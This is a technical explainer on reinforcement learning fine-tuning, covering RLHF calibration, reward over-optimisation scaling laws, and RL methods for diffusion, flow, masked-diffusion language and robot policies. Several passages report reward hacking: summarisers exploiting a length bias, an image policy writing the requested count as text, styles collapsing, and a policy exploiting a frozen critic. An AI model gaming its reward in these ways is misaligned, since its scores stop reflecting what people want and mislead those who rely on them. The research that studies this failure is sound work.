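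Li and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce variety this much. Entrocraft raised the share of AIME 2025 problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts by 50% relative to the baseline. These measurements all concern mathematics with verifiable rewards, so they do not show whether entropy control would preserve different styles or opinions in a model trained on human preferences.

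Reinforcement learning can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI tested this with multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and how often that answer was correct rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

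The formula for the best policy shows why this could happen even with a perfect reward. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. A calibrated reference model gives A a probability of 0.7. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the probability the model gave it, the average rewards for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.992. Accuracy rises from 58% to almost 70%, but the model is now overconfident, because A is still right only 70% of the time.

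### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

If the reward comes from a learned model, concentrating on the highest-scoring responses also concentrates on the reward model's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation policies against an early reward model with different KL penalties. People then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Three of the 1.3-billion-parameter policies had these divergences:

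| β | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

A divergence of 19 means that a summary written by the policy is typically about 180 million times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled N summaries from the reference model and kept the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. With 512 summaries the divergence is only 5.2, and reaching 19 would take almost 500 million summaries.

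Human preference rose with light optimisation, then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. Eventually, the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's choices. The final policies used a β of 0.05 with a later reward model, so that value was not too low in itself. These policies had divergences of 14.0 and 18.0, and people preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The paper also includes samples from a policy with a divergence of 250.

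One known error in the reward models was a bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. A policy could therefore gain reward by writing more than people wanted.

Gao and colleagues studied the pattern systematically in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

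gold score = d (u − v log d), where d = √KL,

and u and v are fitted constants. The score rises at first, peaks when log d = u/v − 1, and then falls, while the smaller reward model's own score keeps rising.

Their work left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true improvement:

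gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit comes from a simplified model in which the true scores follow a bell curve. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit.

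Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. If p were 1, the logarithm would be 11.8 and the largest possible gain would be 4.9σ. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise that gain by only 3%. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not a recommended KL budget, because a smaller p would lower the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relation with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The fit may not carry over to human judges or to policies trained with PPO, because the study used a model as the judge and optimised either by choosing the best of N responses or by directly shifting probability towards high-scoring ones.

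Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in DPO and related methods, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The falling win rate in He and colleagues' DPO experiment fits this pattern.

Keeping the policy random is not enough to keep training stable. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus while training Pythia models on a learned preference reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily from the reference model but did not collapse immediately. Training with the KL penalty remained stable, even at a higher learning rate.

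## Policies that generate by denoising, and policies for robots

Image generators, some newer language models and many robot policies refine a whole output over many steps, starting from random noise or a sequence of mask tokens. Policy gradient methods need the log-probability of the output, but these designs have no formula that computes it quickly. Researchers can treat each refinement step as an action with its own probability, estimate the probability of the whole output, or pass the reward's gradient directly back through the network.

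### Treating each denoising step as an action

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with pure noise, x_T, and sampling a slightly cleaner version at each step until it reaches the finished image, x₀. Many sequences of noisy images can end in the same finished image, so its probability is an integral over all of them, which is impractical to compute.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the integral with a method called DDPO. The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image x_t. The action is the next image, x_{t−1}. Standard samplers draw it from a Gaussian whose mean μ comes from the network and whose standard deviation σ_t follows a fixed schedule, so each step has an exact log-density:

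log π(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) = −Σ (x_{t−1,i} − μᵢ)² / (2σ_t²) − n log σ_t − 0.919n,

where the sum covers the n numbers that make up the image. This is the formula for a simulated robot's torques, with one σ for every number.

The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished image, x₀. DDPO multiplies this score by the gradient of every step's log-density. The score depends only on x₀, so raising its average over denoising sequences also raises its average over images. DDPO therefore doesn't have to compute the integral over denoising sequences that gives an image's probability density.

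Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, which compresses an image to 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, and used 50 denoising steps per image. Generating an image therefore takes about 819,000 random draws, and the model receives a single score for all of them.

Black and colleagues made four updates per batch of 256 images, with PPO's clipping range set to 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2. The range is probably so small because Black's PyTorch code averages the log-density over the numbers in the image. When the averaged ratio reaches its upper bound, the full density of that denoising step is about five times its old value. GSPO also needs tight bounds because it averages log-probabilities over the tokens in a response.

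The trainer also has to match the sampler. Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt by combining two noise predictions:

w × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it).

Black and colleagues set w to 5. When they trained only the prompt-conditioned prediction, performance fell quickly after the first round, so they trained the combined prediction that the sampler uses.

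One of DDPO's rewards was a predictor of aesthetic quality, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.63 using 20,000 scored images. It also beat reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action and uses the ordinary diffusion training loss in place of the image's log-probability.

The policy raised its aesthetic score by turning realistic pictures into artistic drawings, which may or may not be what the raters intended. It more clearly exploited a different reward, which measured how well a vision-language model's description of each image matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The policy learned to write the requested number in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They looked through the saved versions of each model and chose the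 last one before its images deteriorated.

### A KL penalty for image policies

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, treated denoising steps as actions in the same way but added a KL penalty. The divergence between two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities. Fan and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the images the policy generates. If both models use the same σ_t, each step's divergence is simple:

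KL = Σ (μᵢ − μ_ref,i)² / (2σ_t²).

Penalising the sum therefore limits how far the finished images can drift. It may also penalise harmless changes, because two models could produce the same images through different intermediate steps. To save computation, DPOK drops the gradient term that accounts for how earlier steps affect the noisy images that later steps receive. A KL penalty in a language model's loss omits the corresponding term.

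The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on human assessments of images. Fan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of four prompts, using 20,000 images per prompt. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on 20,000 images from the original model, weighted by reward. Eight human raters preferred the reinforcement learning images on average, for both prompt match and quality.

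They also trained on larger sets of prompts:

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-CoCo | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The steady aesthetic scores suggest that the policy did not gain reward by making uglier pictures. In a test on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

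A policy can reach a high reward without the penalty. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty on DPOK's four prompts and exceeded the published DPOK scores. But for the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images, while the policy was still training on ImageReward.

### Why flow models need added noise

Many newer image generators use flow matching. In training, the program mixes a real image x₀ with noise x₁,

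x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and the network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until t reaches 0.

These steps are deterministic, and the only randomness is in the starting noise (*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, 2026). A step with one possible outcome has no density to differentiate, and computing the finished image's density takes a lot of computation because it requires tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes space. Deterministic steps also limit how much the policy explores.

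Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced the deterministic sampler with a random one. For a step of size h, the update is

x_{t−h} = x_t − hv − h(σ_t²/2t) n̂ + σ_t √h ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and n̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the original noise. The sampler removes a little extra of the estimated noise and puts new noise in its place. With very small steps, the two changes balance, and the images at every noise level follow the same distribution as before.

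Suppose one number in the image is 0.4 when t is 0.5, the predicted velocity is 1, h is 0.1 and σ_t is 0.7. The deterministic step gives 0.300. The estimated noise is 0.9, so the random sampler removes an extra 0.044 and draws the next value from a Gaussian with mean 0.256 and standard deviation 0.221. The rest of the method is the same as DDPO, with an exact log-density for each step and a squared difference of means for the KL penalty.

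The amount of noise is σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), where a is adjustable. In tests on drawing text, learning was slow with a at 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7. Much larger values ruined the images and left the policy with no reward.

Liu and colleagues also trained with 10 sampling steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only needs to rank images within a group, and the ranking was still informative. After training, the model uses all 40 steps to generate images for users.

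Later methods add noise more sparingly. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a speech generator, adds noise and computes gradients only in a window of early steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and bases its updates on distances between samples.

### Flow-GRPO with a learned preference reward

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of images. Each group had 24 images, and β was 0.01. They measured PickScore on test prompts and the other scores on DrawBench prompts:

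| Measure | Original model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the reward) | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

PickScore converts score gaps into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. For two images with the average gap of 1.59, it predicts that 83% of people would choose the one from the policy trained with the penalty. The other rows are also automatic scores, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward may share some of PickScore's mistakes because they also learned from preferences.

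Without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. This was the main problem, and none of the scores revealed it because each rates one image at a time. The penalty preserved variety but lowered PickScore by 0.10 and required longer training.

Exploitation was easier to see with automatically checked rewards. When the reward was for drawing the right objects in the right colours and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the KL penalty. Without the penalty, however, image quality declined, with DeQA falling from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. Black and colleagues had cited evidence that a KL penalty might work no better than stopping training early. Here, stopping early did not achieve both high accuracy and good image quality, while training with the penalty eventually did.

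### Language models that fill in masked text

A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of mask tokens. At each step, it predicts a token for every masked position, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked. It can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

This makes the probability of a response hard to compute. Suppose the response is "very sorry". With both words masked, the model gives "very" a probability of 0.3 and "sorry" 0.5. Filling in "very" first raises "sorry" to 0.8, so the response has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Filling in "sorry" first lowers "very" to 0.2, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the sampler picks the order at random, the probability is 0.17, the average of the two. Ten tokens have about 3.6 million possible orders, and *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*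 (2026) describes the exact calculation as intractable.

Researchers instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO). In the example, the ELBO is the average of the two orders' log-probabilities, which is −1.86. The true log-probability is log 0.17, or −1.77. The bound would be exact if both orders gave the same probability.

Even the bound has to be estimated from samples. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a common estimator: hide m of the response's L tokens at random, add up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens, and multiply by L/m. If hiding one word and hiding both are equally likely, the example has three possible results:

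| Hidden | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "very" | 25% | 2 × log 0.2 = −3.22 |
| "sorry" | 25% | 2 × log 0.8 = −0.45 |
| Both | 50% | log 0.3 + log 0.5 = −1.90 |

The average is −1.86, as it should be, but any single estimate can be far off.

### How LLaDA 1.5 reduces the noise

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 350,000 preference pairs, using DPO instead of policy gradients. The DPO loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, because the policy and the reference model each evaluate the preferred and the rejected response. Zhu and colleagues replaced all four with estimated bounds. Noise in these estimates biases the loss, because it is a curved function of them.

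They reduced the noise by averaging eight masked copies of each response, drawing a random masking level for each copy, and using the same masks for the policy and the reference model. Sharing masks helps because DPO needs only the difference between the two models. If the models were identical, shared masks would give a difference of exactly zero, while separate masks could give 2.77 in the example.

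The ablation shows how much each choice matters. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics, and Arena-Hard uses a language-model judge to compare responses:

| Masking levels × masks per level | Shared masks | Variance of the preference score | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 14.3 |
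| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 15.6 |

Using separate masks made the variance about 1,000 times as large, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score was its highest. Lower variance usually helped, but it is a poor predictor of model quality.

LLaDA scored 78.6 on GSM8K and 10.0 on Arena-Hard before preference training. Even the noisiest version with shared masks gained 3.5 points on Arena-Hard, so most of the 4.3-point improvement there came simply from training on the pairs. Using eight masked copies instead of one accounts for 3.2 of the 4.7 points gained on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues used a reward model to select data and replaced some responses with ones from stronger language models, so the pairs did not purely reflect human judgements.

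### Newer estimates for masked models

Several 2026 papers look for better probabilities to use in policy gradients. *GDSD* (2026) warns that the bound's bias can make training collapse, although the bound takes little compute to estimate and works with as few as four masked copies.

*DACA-GRPO* (2026) addresses a different error, which some methods make by hiding the whole response and scoring every token in one run, as though the tokens were independent. In the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 instead of 0.17. *DACA-GRPO* splits the tokens into K groups and hides one group at a time, so most of the response is visible when the model scores each token. With two groups, the example gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This product is not a true probability either, and computing it takes K runs of the model.

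The sampler can also record the order in which it filled in the tokens. The probability of one recorded sequence of steps is computable, even though the sum over all sequences is not. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) calls this calculation sequential masking, and DDPO takes the same approach for images. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of positions as part of the action. If the model's confidence determines where it writes next, the log-probability needs a term for the position as well as one for the token. The paper reports that including the position term greatly improves performance.

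### Passing the reward's gradient through the generator

An image reward model is a neural network, so a trainer could differentiate its score with respect to the image and backpropagate through the denoising steps, instead of using the score only as a multiplier. Fan and colleagues decided against this because it takes a lot of memory over many steps and can be numerically unstable.

Text poses a further obstacle because no gradient passes through the choice of a token. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, worked around this with ELF, a language model that denoises a vector for every token position and picks the tokens only at the end. They trained a critic to predict from the partly denoised vectors whether the final answer would be correct. They then had the policy take one denoising step and backpropagated the critic's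 gradient through that step to the policy's weights. Soft actor-critic trains robot policies in a similar way.

They compared this with a policy gradient on four kinds of puzzle, using a model with 105 million parameters and automatically checked answers:

| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Policy gradient | Gradient through the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.8% | 42.6% | 49.7% |
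| Sudoku | 64.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.2% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| Game24 | 44.0% | 47.4% | 58.2% |

To find out why, Han and colleagues split a set of attempts into two halves and checked whether both halves gave similar gradients. With up to 2,048 attempts, the policy gradients agreed no better than noise, while 256 attempts were enough for the gradients through the critic to agree. Estimating the policy gradient requires working out which of many random numbers helped, whereas the critic's gradient gives a direction for each of them.

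The critic in these runs kept learning as the policy changed. When Han and colleagues stopped updating it, the policy learned to exploit it. The predicted probability of success approached 1, while actual accuracy on Game24 fell to 0.5% after peaking at 49.3%. RLHF usually freezes its reward model, so a direct gradient could speed up over-optimisation, though Han and colleagues did not test learned rewards.

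The gains also depended on the sampler used in training. When tested with the full 64-step sampler, a policy trained with a 16-step sampler scored 9.4 points lower on Game24 than one trained with all 64 steps.

### Output heads for robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Most use a pretrained vision-language model as the trunk and add an action head. *ActionCache* (2026) divides the heads into those that generate actions token by token and those that use diffusion or flow matching.

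With action tokens, the program divides each command's range into bins and gives each bin a token. Suppose an arm needs seven commands per movement, with 256 bins each. The head outputs seven tokens, and the movement's log-probability is the sum of those tokens' log-softmax values. Every update for ordinary language models then works unchanged, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. The drawbacks are that binning rounds the commands and that generation is slow, because the model has to run once per token.

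A Gaussian head, like those of the small simulated robots, outputs all the commands at once and has an exact log-density, but its distribution has only one peak. If demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often, a Gaussian fitted to their movements has its mean in the middle, where the obstacle is. Tokens and flow heads can represent both routes.

A flow head starts with noise and refines it into a chunk of several future movements at once. *π_RL* (2025), which fine-tunes such policies with reinforcement learning, gives the basic step as adding the predicted velocity times the step size to the current chunk. This is the same deterministic sampler, so the density is missing here as it is for an image generator.

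| Head | Probability available | Policy updates it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Action tokens | Exact, for each token and for the whole movement | PPO, GRPO and DPO without changes |
| Gaussian | Exact density for the whole movement | PPO and other policy gradients, or gradients through a critic |
| Flow, deterministic | No cheap density | Gradients through a critic |
| Flow or diffusion with random steps | Exact density for each denoising step | PPO or GRPO on the denoising steps |
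| Plain regression | None | Gradients through a critic, or policy gradients after adding noise |

The last row covers heads that output a single movement instead of a distribution over movements. *A1* (2026) offers both this kind of head and a flow head on the same trunk.

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) shows how to apply PPO to a robot policy that denoises. It treats the denoising steps that produce each movement as a decision process nested inside a larger one, which consists of the robot's movements and their rewards. If an episode has 50 chunks of movement and each takes four denoising steps, PPO has 200 Gaussian actions to train on. The paper reports that training only the last few denoising steps is often enough.

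This approach is feasible for large models too. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters whose flow head needs four steps per action chunk. The trunk runs once per chunk and all four steps reuse its output, so treating each step as an action would add little computation. The model was trained on demonstrations.

### Preferences and learned rewards for large robot policies

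Demonstrations are still the usual training data for VLA models, according to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). As an example of preference training, the paper names GRAPE (2024), which applies a DPO-style loss to whole robot trajectories. GRAPE used a policy with action tokens, which supplies the exact log-probabilities DPO needs. The preferences came from task success and from costs that a vision-language model helped define, rather than from people comparing clips.

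Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, from 2025, has a flow head and avoids the probability problem in another way, with a training method that never requires the density of an action. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and step in to correct the robot. A critic learns from the labels, and the program uses it to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on the recorded actions by ordinary supervised learning, with the mark as an extra input, and the robot runs with that input set to "better". The company reports that on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the method more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

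A success label carries less information than the comparisons in the 2017 experiments because it can't distinguish a careful success from a clumsy one. That kind of difference led people to prefer a simulated walker on two legs. Flow-GRPO's results suggest that a learned preference reward could also train a flow head for robots, but a robot can't make 24 attempts from exactly the same starting point as easily as an image generator can.
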